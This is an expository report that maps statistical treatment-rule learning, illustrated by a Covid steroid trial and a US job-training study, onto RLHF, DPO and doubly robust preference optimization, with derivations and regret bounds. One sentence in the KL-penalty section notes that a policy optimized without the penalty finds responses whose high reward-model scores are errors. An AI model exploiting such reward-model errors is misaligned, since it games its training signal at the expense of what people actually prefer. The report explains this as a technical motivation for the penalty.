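# Statistical policy learning from econometrics and medicine as a guide to learning from human ratings

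## The two fields and their shared notation

Statistical policy learning is the study of how to choose a decision rule from data. A rule assigns an action to each case, such as a drug to a patient or a training place to a job seeker. The data are records of earlier cases, each with the action someone took and the outcome that followed. Econometricians and biostatisticians have worked on this since the early 2000s, and much of their work establishes guarantees on how far a rule learned from a given number of records can fall short of the best available rule.

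Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots. People compare a model's responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The trained model is also a rule, from prompts to responses, learned from noisy records of people's judgments of a model's responses. How much of the older theory applies to RLHF depends on how closely the parts of the two problems correspond.

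### A drug trial and a training programme

In the spring of 2020, as part of the RECOVERY trial, hospitals in the United Kingdom randomly assigned Covid-19 patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus dexamethasone, a steroid. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the final results of this comparison for 6,425 patients.

The symbol $x$ stands for what the doctors know about a patient when they choose a treatment, and $a$ stands for the action, with $a=1$ for the drug and $a=0$ for usual care. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$, whether the patient would be alive 28 days later with the drug, and $Y(0)$, the same without it. The drug's effect on that patient is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody ever observes this effect, because each patient gets only one of the two treatments.

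Randomisation gets around this for averages. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, the two groups have the same potential outcomes on average, and the difference in their death rates estimates the average effect. The *propensity*, $e(a\mid x)$, is the probability that the data-collecting process picks action $a$ for a case $x$. RECOVERY assigned patients two to one in favour of usual care, so the propensity of dexamethasone was about one third for everybody. When doctors choose the treatment, the propensity is unknown and may depend on things no one recorded. Statisticians then have to assume that, among patients with the same $x$, the choice was unrelated to the potential outcomes (*unconfoundedness*). They also need *overlap*, meaning that each action had a real chance of occurring. RECOVERY left out patients whose doctors thought the drug was clearly needed or clearly ruled out, so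 it provides no evidence about them.

The effect of dexamethasone varied with how ill the patients were. Among those on a ventilator, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among those on oxygen only, 23.3% died with it and 26.2% without. Among those with no breathing support, more died with the drug (17.8%) than without it (14.0%).

A *policy* $\pi$ maps each case to an action. With three groups of patients and two actions there are eight policies that leave nothing to chance, and a set of candidates like this is a *policy class*, $\Pi$. The *welfare* (or value) of a policy is the average outcome if it governed everyone's treatment:

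$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\pi(X))\,\big].$$

Calzetta, Aiello and colleagues (2021), in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, tabulated the trial's deaths by group, and welfare follows from their counts by simple weighting. Treating nobody, 25.7% of patients die. Treating everybody, 22.9% die. Treating only the patients on oxygen or a ventilator brings the figure to about 22.0%, the lowest of the eight. The *regret* of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is what it gives up against the best policy in the class:

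$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi).$$

So treating everybody has a regret of about 0.9 percentage points, or nine deaths per thousand patients. But regret is relative to the policy class. If a hospital could only give the drug to all its Covid patients or to none, treating everybody would be the best available policy and its regret would be zero.

These estimates are uncertain. For patients with no breathing support, Horby and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.55 for the ratio of death rates, which is consistent with no harm. Calzetta and colleagues treat the same deaths as evidence of significant harm, with one extra death for every 27 such patients treated. But applying the usual standard error for a difference between two proportions to their counts gives an interval of roughly −0.2 to 7.7 percentage points, which includes zero, so their stronger conclusion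 looks unreliable. Because the policy that looks best in the sample may not be the best one, the theory gives bounds on regret, typically averaged over all the samples the study might have drawn.

The policy class matters more in the training example. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, reanalysed the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, which randomised 11,204 American adults into or out of eligibility for training and job-search help. The propensity of eligibility was two thirds, and the outcome was earnings over the next 30 months. They considered policies that used only years of education and the previous year's earnings. They left out race, gender and age because officials usually cannot use them. They also wanted characteristics that officials can verify, since the estimates would be distorted if applicants could misreport their characteristics to get into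 the programme.

Offering the programme to everyone raised earnings by an estimated 1,157 dollars per person. The best rule with one cut-off on education and one on prior earnings raised them by an estimated 1,277 dollars, and the best rule with a straight-line boundary based on both raised them by 1,408. Empirical welfare maximization (EWM) finds such rules by estimating the welfare of every rule in a class and choosing the one with the highest estimate. A much more flexible rule reached 1,867 dollars, but it divided the population into patches that would be hard to defend as public eligibility criteria. The ranking is uncertain. The 95% interval for the straight-line rule runs from 592 to 2,225 dollars, and because the rules were chosen and evaluated on the same sample, the estimates for the more flexible classes are probably too high.

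Analysts also have to choose what counts as welfare, because the data cannot determine whether to subtract a programme's cost to the government. This programme cost about 774 dollars per person assigned to it. When Kitagawa and Tetenov subtracted that cost, the estimated gain from treating everyone fell to 385 dollars, and the share of applicants covered by the best cut-off rule fell from 93% to 83%.

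### From ratings to a trained model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(a\mid x)$, where $x$ is now the prompt and $a$ the response. A language model is therefore a randomised policy. Most RLHF papers use $y$ for the response, but this report uses $a$ because statisticians use $Y$ for the outcome.

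Developers first train the model to predict text from a large corpus, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers written by people. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then collect comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The label records a preference for the second answer. A record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".

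To get from labels to something a developer can maximise, RLHF assumes that each response has a hidden score, its *reward* $r(x,a)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of zero gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of one gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from the way economists model choice. In this model, a rater perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape), their difference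 follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula.

The *reward model* is the function $r$ that makes the observed labels most probable, so fitting it means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,a_{w,i})-r(x_i,a_{l,i})\big).$$

In practice, $r$ is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting only this last layer is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, each with several thousand entries in mid-sized models. The likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so adding to $r$ any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged.

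With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy that scores well on it without straying far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ is its weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an estimate, and a policy optimized without the penalty will find responses whose high scores are errors.

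This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$ over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting for $r$, the expression in large square brackets becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and their rewards differ by one. With $\beta=1$ the better response rises to 73%. With $\beta=0.1$ it rises above 99.99%.

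No one can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because the sum runs over every possible response. The standard pipeline instead approximates $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model's probabilities in small, capped steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution and solves it for the reward:

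$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels, and the intractable sum disappears with it. Put what remains into the likelihood, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model $\pi$ under training, flip the sign, and the result is the DPO loss:

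$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

This is maximum likelihood again, with the policy taking the place of the reward. A small $\beta$ can require a large change in the policy. To represent a 73% preference with $\beta=0.1$, training has to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. If Bradley–Terry holds and the model can represent $\pi^*$, DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same target policy. Their results differ when data are scarce or the assumptions fail. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can do better when either problem is the main concern.

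### Where the terms match

Many RLHF methods handle each prompt as a separate case with one decision, as a doctor treats a patient once and records the result. Under this view, the two fields' terms correspond as follows.

| Policy learning | RLHF | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or applicant, $x$ | Prompt, $x$ | Loose: the rater is missing from $x$, and often wrote the prompt |
| Treatment, $a$ | Response, $a$ | Loose: a handful of treatments against an endless supply of texts |
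| Propensity, $e(a\mid x)$ | Probability of sampling the response | Close if the developer kept records of the model and its settings |
| Outcome, $Y$ | Preference label | Loose: a judgement about two responses, where $Y$ measures the result of one treatment |
| Potential outcomes | The labels a rater would give to every possible pair | Close in form |
| Expected outcome given $x$ and $a$ | Reward model, $r(x,a)$ | Loose: known only up to a shift for each prompt |
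| Treatment rule, $\pi$ | The trained model, $\pi$ | Close, though treatment rules are seldom random |
| Policy class, $\Pi$ | Whatever the network can represent | Loose: the KL penalty charges for distance and forbids nothing |
| Welfare, $V(\pi)$ | Average reward, or win rate against another model | Loose: both rest on raters' opinions |

A developer who samples responses from a known language model can calculate the exact propensity of each one, whereas researchers using medical records usually have to estimate the probability that a doctor would choose a given drug. Developers lose this advantage when a dataset pools responses from many models without recording their probabilities.

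The first row of the table is open to dispute. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the covariate, equivalent to a patient's characteristics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the human rater as the patient, and the prompt and both responses together as the treatment. The difference matters when people rate answers to their own questions. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. A reward model fitted to everyone's labels would learn that niche questions call for jargon, when the preference actually comes from the people who tend to ask them. This is the same confounding that arises when patients choose their own treatment. Assigning prompts at random would remove it, although raters would still differ in what they like. For deciding how a deployed model should answer, it is more convenient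 to treat the prompt as the covariate, since the model acts on the prompt. But information about the rater then has to go into $x$ as well, and most datasets have little of it.

The second row, overlap, poses a more basic problem. Overlap requires every prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of appearing in the data, which is unachievable in practice for text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, each often seen by at most one rater. By contrast, the smallest of RECOVERY's six combinations of group and treatment had more than three hundred patients. A reward model has to generalise from texts it has seen to texts it has not, and the older theory gives much weaker guarantees for such extrapolation.

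### Origins and present use

Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, framed the econometric problem as that of a planner who has data from a randomised experiment and must choose a treatment for each kind of person. He proposed judging the planner's rule by its largest possible regret. Manski later traced the idea to his work in the 1990s on data from which one cannot tell even which of two treatments is better on average, and to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. In biostatistics, Susan Murphy in 2003 and James Robins in 2004 studied sequences of treatments, in which each decision draws on the patient's history so far. In 2012, Zhao and colleagues introduced outcome-weighted learning, which treats learning a treatment rule as a classification problem. Kitagawa and Tetenov published the final version of their paper in 2018. *Fairness-Aware and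 Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) traces the subsequent work through Athey and Wager, who dealt with unknown propensities in 2021, to methods for more than two treatments in 2023. RLHF developed separately, from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons by way of machine learning, though Manski also contributed to that family of models with a 1975 paper on estimating random-utility models of choice. Work explicitly joining the two fields is recent. In 2025, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied potential outcomes to preference data, and Xu and colleagues adapted doubly robust estimation, which tolerates an error in one of its two component models, to preference optimisation.

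Human ratings are now one training signal among several. Zeng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still present demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline. But a capable language model can compare responses in place of people, and Liu and colleagues report that such AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. This replaces the human preference probability with a proxy, and the proxy's biases pass into the trained model. Many systems keep some human labels as an anchor. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards from a program that checks whether the answer is right. This signal is closer to a trial outcome than a rating is, because it scores a single response and has little noise. The difficulty becomes finding any correct responses to learn from. Programs also cannot check tone, tact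 or most questions of helpfulness, so human or AI judges still assess those.

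## Estimating and maximising the value of an untried rule

The RECOVERY trial assigned dexamethasone at random, so no hospital followed the rule "treat only patients on oxygen or a ventilator". Similarly, a developer who wants to change a language model has ratings of the old model's responses but has not yet seen the new model's. In both cases, evidence about the untried rule has to come from records made under a different one. Statisticians have three standard estimators of an untried rule's value, and empirical welfare maximization (EWM) uses such estimates to choose among rules.

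### Three estimators

Let $\mu(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x]$ be the average outcome of action $a$ among cases of kind $x$, and let $A_i$ be the action in record $i$. The most direct approach is to fit a regression $\hat\mu$ to the records and average its predictions for the actions the rule would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{OM}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\mu\big(X_i,\pi(X_i)\big).$$

This *outcome-model* estimator uses every record, but any systematic error in the regression carries over to the estimate. A regression that fitted a single effect of dexamethasone for all patients would miss any harm to those with no breathing support, even with data from a larger trial.

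*Inverse propensity weighting* needs no regression. It keeps only the records in which the action happened to match the rule, and divides each outcome by the probability of that match:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i .$$

In RECOVERY, a patient on oxygen who got the drug counts three times, because only one in three such patients got it. A patient with no breathing support who got usual care counts one and a half times. Patients whose treatment went against the rule count zero. To see why this is right on average, take a single kind of case $x$. The rule's action turns up with probability $e(\pi(x)\mid x)$, and when it does, the average outcome is $\mu(x,\pi(x))$ by unconfoundedness. The expected contribution of such a case is therefore

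$$e(\pi(x)\mid x)\cdot\frac{\mu(x,\pi(x))}{e(\pi(x)\mid x)}=\mu(x,\pi(x)).$$

Dividing by the propensity requires overlap, because an action with a propensity of zero never appears in the records. Even with overlap, the estimate can be noisy, because a record with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

With weighting, adding the same constant to every outcome can also change which rule looks best in a finite sample, though it should not. This happens because the weights of the matching records average only approximately one. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that a researcher could therefore change the chosen rule just by recoding the outcome. They propose subtracting the sample mean from every outcome first.

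The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the regression's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors that the regression makes on the matching records:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu\big(X_i,\pi(X_i)\big)+\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\hat e(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $\hat e$ is an estimate of the propensity, or the true propensity if the analyst knows it. For a case of kind $x$, with every function evaluated at the rule's action, the expected value of the bracket is $\hat\mu+(e/\hat e)(\mu-\hat\mu)$. Subtracting the truth, $\mu$, leaves the bias:

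$$\big(\hat\mu-\mu\big)\left(1-\frac{e}{\hat e}\right).$$

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is a product of two errors, one in the regression and one in the propensity, so it vanishes if either is right. Suppose half of a group of patients got the treatment that a rule recommends, but an analyst puts the share at 40%, and the regression predicts 70% survival under that treatment when the truth is 60%. The regression alone is 10 points too high. Weighting alone gives $0.6\times 0.5/0.4$, or 75%, which is 15 points too high. The doubly robust estimate has a bias of $0.1\times(1-1.25)$, so it is only 2.5 points too low.

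### Choosing the rule that looks best

Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate welfare in EWM with inverse propensity weighting. Finding the rule with the highest estimate is hard for many classes of rules, because moving a boundary slightly either changes nobody's treatment or switches someone's abruptly. They use integer programming to find it for problems of moderate size.

The main alternative, the *plug-in* approach, estimates the treatment effect for each kind of person and treats those with a positive estimate. *Bridging the Gap between Empirical Welfare Maximization and Conditional Average Treatment Effect* (Kato, 2025) shows that the two approaches are closely related. EWM gives the same answer as a least-squares regression on a noisy estimate of each person's effect, if the regression may predict only $+1$ (treat) or $-1$ (do not treat). An ordinary regression uses its flexibility to estimate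 the size of the effect, whereas EWM needs only the sign.

The regret guarantee starts from a short argument. Let $\hat\pi$ be the EWM rule and $\pi$ any other rule in the class. Then

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. Each of the other two is at most the largest estimation error in the class, so regret is at most twice that error. The estimate therefore has to be accurate for all the rules at once, not just for each rule taken alone. The more varied the rules, the more likely it is that one of them fits the noise.

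The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures this variety. It is the largest number of cases, $v$, that can be placed so that rules in the class produce every possible pattern of treated and untreated. For example, a class might consist of rules that treat everyone above an income cut-off or everyone below it. These rules can treat neither, either one alone, or both of two people with different incomes, but they cannot treat only the middle earner of three, so $v=2$. For rules with a straight-line boundary in two characteristics, $v=3$, and each further characteristic adds one.

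Suppose outcomes lie within a range of length $M$ and each of two actions has a propensity of at least $\kappa$. With known propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, whatever the distribution of the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{regret}(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\; C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. So, with the class fixed, four times the data halves the bound. They also prove a limit on every other method. Once $n$ is at least $16v$, any way of turning data into a rule has an expected regret of at least about $0.03\,M\sqrt{v/n}$ under some distribution. No method can therefore have a worst-case regret that shrinks at a faster rate, which is what Kitagawa and Tetenov mean by calling the rate minimax optimal.

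The result gives the rate at which regret shrinks but leaves its size very uncertain. Only the upper bound contains $1/\kappa$. Suppose earnings in the job-training data lay within a range of 100,000 dollars. For the straight-line rule, with 11,204 people and a smallest propensity of one third, the lower bound would be about 48 dollars per person and the upper bound about 4,900 dollars times $C$.

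Regret can also shrink faster when the class contains the best of all possible rules and few people have treatment effects near zero. If the share of people whose effect is smaller than $t$ in absolute value falls like $t^{\alpha}$ as $t$ approaches zero, the bound is of order $(v/n)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. If nobody has an effect close to zero, the rate approaches $1/n$, because the sign of a large effect is easy to learn.

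### The job-training rules

Kitagawa and Tetenov used the job-training study to compare EWM with rules from ordinary regressions on education and prior earnings. Gains are relative to treating nobody, in dollars per member of the population. The last two columns take the programme's cost into account.

| Rule | Share treated | Estimated gain | Share treated, with cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
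| Treat everyone | 100% | 1,157 | 100% | 385 |
| EWM, one cut-off on each characteristic | 93% | 1,277 | 83% | 687 |
| EWM, straight-line boundary | 90% | 1,408 | 90% | 712 |
| Plug-in, linear regression | 100% | 1,157 | 96% | 466 |
| Plug-in, flexible regression | 82% | 1,867 | 69% | 1,257 |

The linear regression and the straight-line EWM rule come from the same class of rules but favour different people. In the regression, the estimated benefit rises with prior earnings, whereas the EWM rule puts a negative weight on prior earnings and so favours people who had earned less. If the true effect is not linear, the regression can give the wrong line however large the sample, but EWM still approaches the best line as the sample grows.

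The table cannot show that EWM found a better line here, though. Treating everyone is one of the rules with a straight-line boundary, and EWM by definition picks the rule among these with the highest estimate in this sample, so its 1,408 dollars could not have come out below the regression's 1,157. A fair comparison would need people whose records were not used to choose either rule.

### Why the class needs a limit

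The guarantee disappears if regret is measured against the best rule of any kind rather than the best rule in the class. Jörg Stoye proved in 2009 that with continuous covariates, and no restriction on the rules or on how outcomes vary with the covariates, minimax regret does not fall as the sample grows. In his setting the minimax-regret rule handles each covariate value separately, and no two people share a value of a continuous covariate, so the old records carry no information about the next person. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018) note in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* that tossing a coin for each person, which ignores the data, is minimax optimal in this setting at any sample size.

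Text has the same difficulty because most prompts a chatbot receives are new, so any guarantee for learning from ratings has to assume that similar prompts call for similar responses.

Restricting the class can exclude good rules, so the best rule left may be poor. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan split regret into *estimation error*, the loss from not finding the best rule in the chosen class, and *approximation error*, how far that best rule falls short of the best one in a larger class. Their example is a scholarship scheme in which the required grade rises with parental income. The class of all such rules has an infinite VC dimension, so the bound above does not apply to it. But the class of rules whose boundaries are made of a few straight pieces has a finite one, and using more pieces approximates the full class more closely.

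Their method, penalised welfare maximization, runs EWM in each of a sequence of classes, subtracts a penalty for overfitting from the estimated welfare of each winning rule, and keeps the rule with the highest result. One version of the penalty gives each person's estimated effect a random sign and measures how much welfare the class appears to achieve on the resulting noise. A simpler version splits the sample and checks each rule on people whose data weren't used to choose it. Neither version requires knowing $v$. The final rule does almost as well as if the planner had known in advance which class best balanced the two errors. The additional loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for any fixed class.

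Developers of language models often do something similar to the sample-splitting version when they compare versions of a model on held-out data. The KL penalty also discourages overfitting, but it has less theory behind it, and developers usually set its weight $\beta$ by trial and error rather than from a measure of how much the model class can overfit.

### When nobody recorded the propensities

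If doctors or caseworkers chose the treatments, an analyst has to estimate the propensities. Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee then slows to the rate at which that estimate improves, which for a flexible model is generally slower than $1/\sqrt n$. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, a draft of the work they published in 2021, recover the faster rate with doubly robust scores. With two actions, and $\hat e(x)$ for the estimated probability of treatment, the score

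$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat\mu(X_i,1)-\hat\mu(X_i,0)+\frac{A_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big)$$

estimates the effect of treating person $i$. The method picks the rule in the class that maximises the sum of $(2\pi(X_i)-1)\hat\Gamma_i$, which adds a person's score if the rule treats them and subtracts it if not.

*Cross-fitting* estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat e$ for each person using models fitted to other people's records, so a flexible model can't look accurate merely by memorising that person's record. Athey and Wager also require the product of the two models' typical errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which allows each error on its own to shrink quite slowly. With 10,000 records, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so two models that are each off by somewhat less than 0.1 would be enough.

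Under these conditions, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{v\,S^*/n}$, where $S^*$ is the variance per record of the most precise possible estimate of the best rule's gain. That variance replaces the cruder $M/\kappa$ in the earlier bound. But the new bound holds only above some sample size that depends on unknown features of the data, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's holds for every $n$. Athey and Wager also still assume either unconfoundedness or an *instrument*, a source of as-good-as-random variation in who gets treated. Doubly robust scores do not correct for unrecorded confounders.

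### From outcomes to comparisons

A preference label involves two responses, so a single response has no outcome $Y$ of its own for an estimator to weight. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a win rate, the probability that a response from a new policy $\pi$ beats one from the reference policy. The policy with the highest win rate does not always have the highest average reward. In this setting, the reference policy independently generates both responses in a record, $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$. The label $Z$ is 1 if the rater prefers $A^{(1)}$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g(x,a,a')$ be the probability that $a$ beats $a'$, and let $w(a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$ be the weight of a response.

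Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy samples $a$ with probability 0.8 and $b$ with probability 0.2. Raters prefer $b$ to $a$ 70% of the time, and identical responses tie, so that each wins half the time. The win rate of the policy "always $b$" follows directly:

$$0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.5=0.66.$$

Weighting gives the same answer from the records alone. Xu and colleagues show that the win rate equals the average of $\tfrac12\big[w(A^{(1)})Z+w(A^{(2)})(1-Z)\big]$, so each response counts, with its weight, when it wins. Here $w(a)=0$ and $w(b)=1/0.2=5$. Pairs with two $a$'s contribute nothing. Pairs with one of each make up 32% of the data, and $b$ wins 70% of them. Pairs with two $b$'s make up 4%, and one of the $b$'s always wins. The average is therefore

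$$\tfrac12\big[0.32\times 0.7\times 5+0.04\times 5\big]=0.66.$$

The doubly robust version again adds weighted errors to a model's predictions. The estimating function for one record is

$$\psi=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,a,A^{(j)})\big]+\frac12\left[\frac{\pi(A^{(1)}\mid X)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^{(1)}\mid X)}-\frac{\pi(A^{(2)}\mid X)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^{(2)}\mid X)}\right]\Big(Z-\hat g(X,A^{(1)},A^{(2)})\Big).$$

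In the first part, the new policy generates responses and the preference model $\hat g$ predicts how they would fare against the recorded ones. The second part uses the labels to correct those predictions. The table shows what each estimator would converge to with unlimited data if a developer's preference model wrongly gave $b$ a 50% chance of beating $a$, or if the developer wrongly believed the sampler chose $a$ and $b$ equally often. The true value is 0.66.

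| Preference model | Sampling probabilities | Preference model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.66 | 0.264 | 0.66 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.264 | 0.564 |

In the last row, the preference model alone has an error of $-0.16$. The assumed weight on $b$ is 2 when it should be 5, so the correction removes two fifths of that error and leaves $-0.096$.

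Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the general version. The estimator's mean squared error is the minimum for any regular estimator, which is of order $1/n$, plus terms for the errors in $\hat g$ and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. These errors affect the bias only through their product. The estimator is as precise as possible in large samples if both models improve with more data and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is essentially Athey and Wager's condition.

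Their training method, *doubly robust preference optimization* (DRPO), maximises the estimated win rate minus a KL penalty. Write $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the relative error in the reference probabilities and $\delta_g$ for the error in the preference model. By Theorem 5, the win rate of the trained policy falls short of the best in its class by at most the order of

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\delta_{\text{ref}}\,\delta_g .$$

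This is the EWM bound with additional terms for the KL penalty and the estimated models, and it does not require Bradley–Terry. Theorem 7 does assume Bradley–Terry, and bounds the loss in average reward for three methods. With $\delta_r$ for the error in the reward model, the bounds are of order

$$\begin{aligned}\text{DRPO:}\quad&\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+\delta_{\text{ref}}\,\delta_r,\\ \text{PPO:}\quad&\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+\delta_r,\\ \text{DPO:}\quad&e^{-c/\beta}+\tfrac1\beta\sqrt{v/n}+\delta_{\text{ref}},\end{aligned}$$

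for some constant $c>0$. PPO thus depends fully on the reward model, and DPO depends fully on the reference probabilities. DRPO has the smallest bound when both contain some error that shrinks slowly. But these are upper limits, and a method with a smaller upper limit does not necessarily lose less. The theorems also assume that the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's stays below a fixed constant, which is a demanding assumption for long texts, where such ratios can explode.

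### How the method did in experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on an artificial task with a known answer, built from IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned a small language model to continue reviews from their first five words, and replaced raters with a sentiment classifier that preferred positive reviews. They then trained a second model on these labels with DPO, and used simulation to find its true win rate against the first, which was 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as a deliberately wrong preference model, and took wrong sampling probabilities from the language model as it was before fine-tuning. Over 500 repetitions, the estimator's error was much larger when the preference model and the sampling probabilities were both wrong than when at least one was right.

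They repeated the test with a model of 7 billion parameters. These are the mean squared errors of the estimated win rate:

| Ingredients | 500 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong sampling probabilities | 0.0669 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

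If an estimator has no lasting bias, six times as much data should cut its mean squared error to about a sixth. That is roughly what happened when the sampling probabilities and the preference model were both right, and the error fell even faster when only the sampling probabilities were wrong. When only the preference model was wrong, it fell by a third and then almost stopped falling, at a typical error of about 13 percentage points. In theory, this error should also go to zero. It probably stalled because Xu and colleagues capped the weights, here at 100, to keep the variance down, and capped weights only partly correct a wrong preference model.

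The training experiments compared DRPO with PPO, DPO and seven variants of DPO on two real datasets. In the TL;DR dataset, models write short summaries of Reddit posts. The available reference model had been trained on a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities did not match the process that produced the rated summaries. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, DRPO beat both PPO and DPO by a wide margin. Its win rates against the variants were 57.5% (ORPO), 63.5% (cDPO), 65% (rDPO), 69.5% (RSO), 72.5% (Dr. DPO), 90% (CPO) and 98.5% (IPO).

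Another language model judged these contests, and no people rated the final summaries. Xu and colleagues identify the judge as OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main text but as GPT-4o-mini, also from OpenAI, in the appendix. The largest margins also call for caution. IPO and DRPO have the same objective when data are unlimited, so tuning probably explains part of the 98.5% win rate. Xu and colleagues searched for good PPO settings but mostly ran the DPO variants at default settings.

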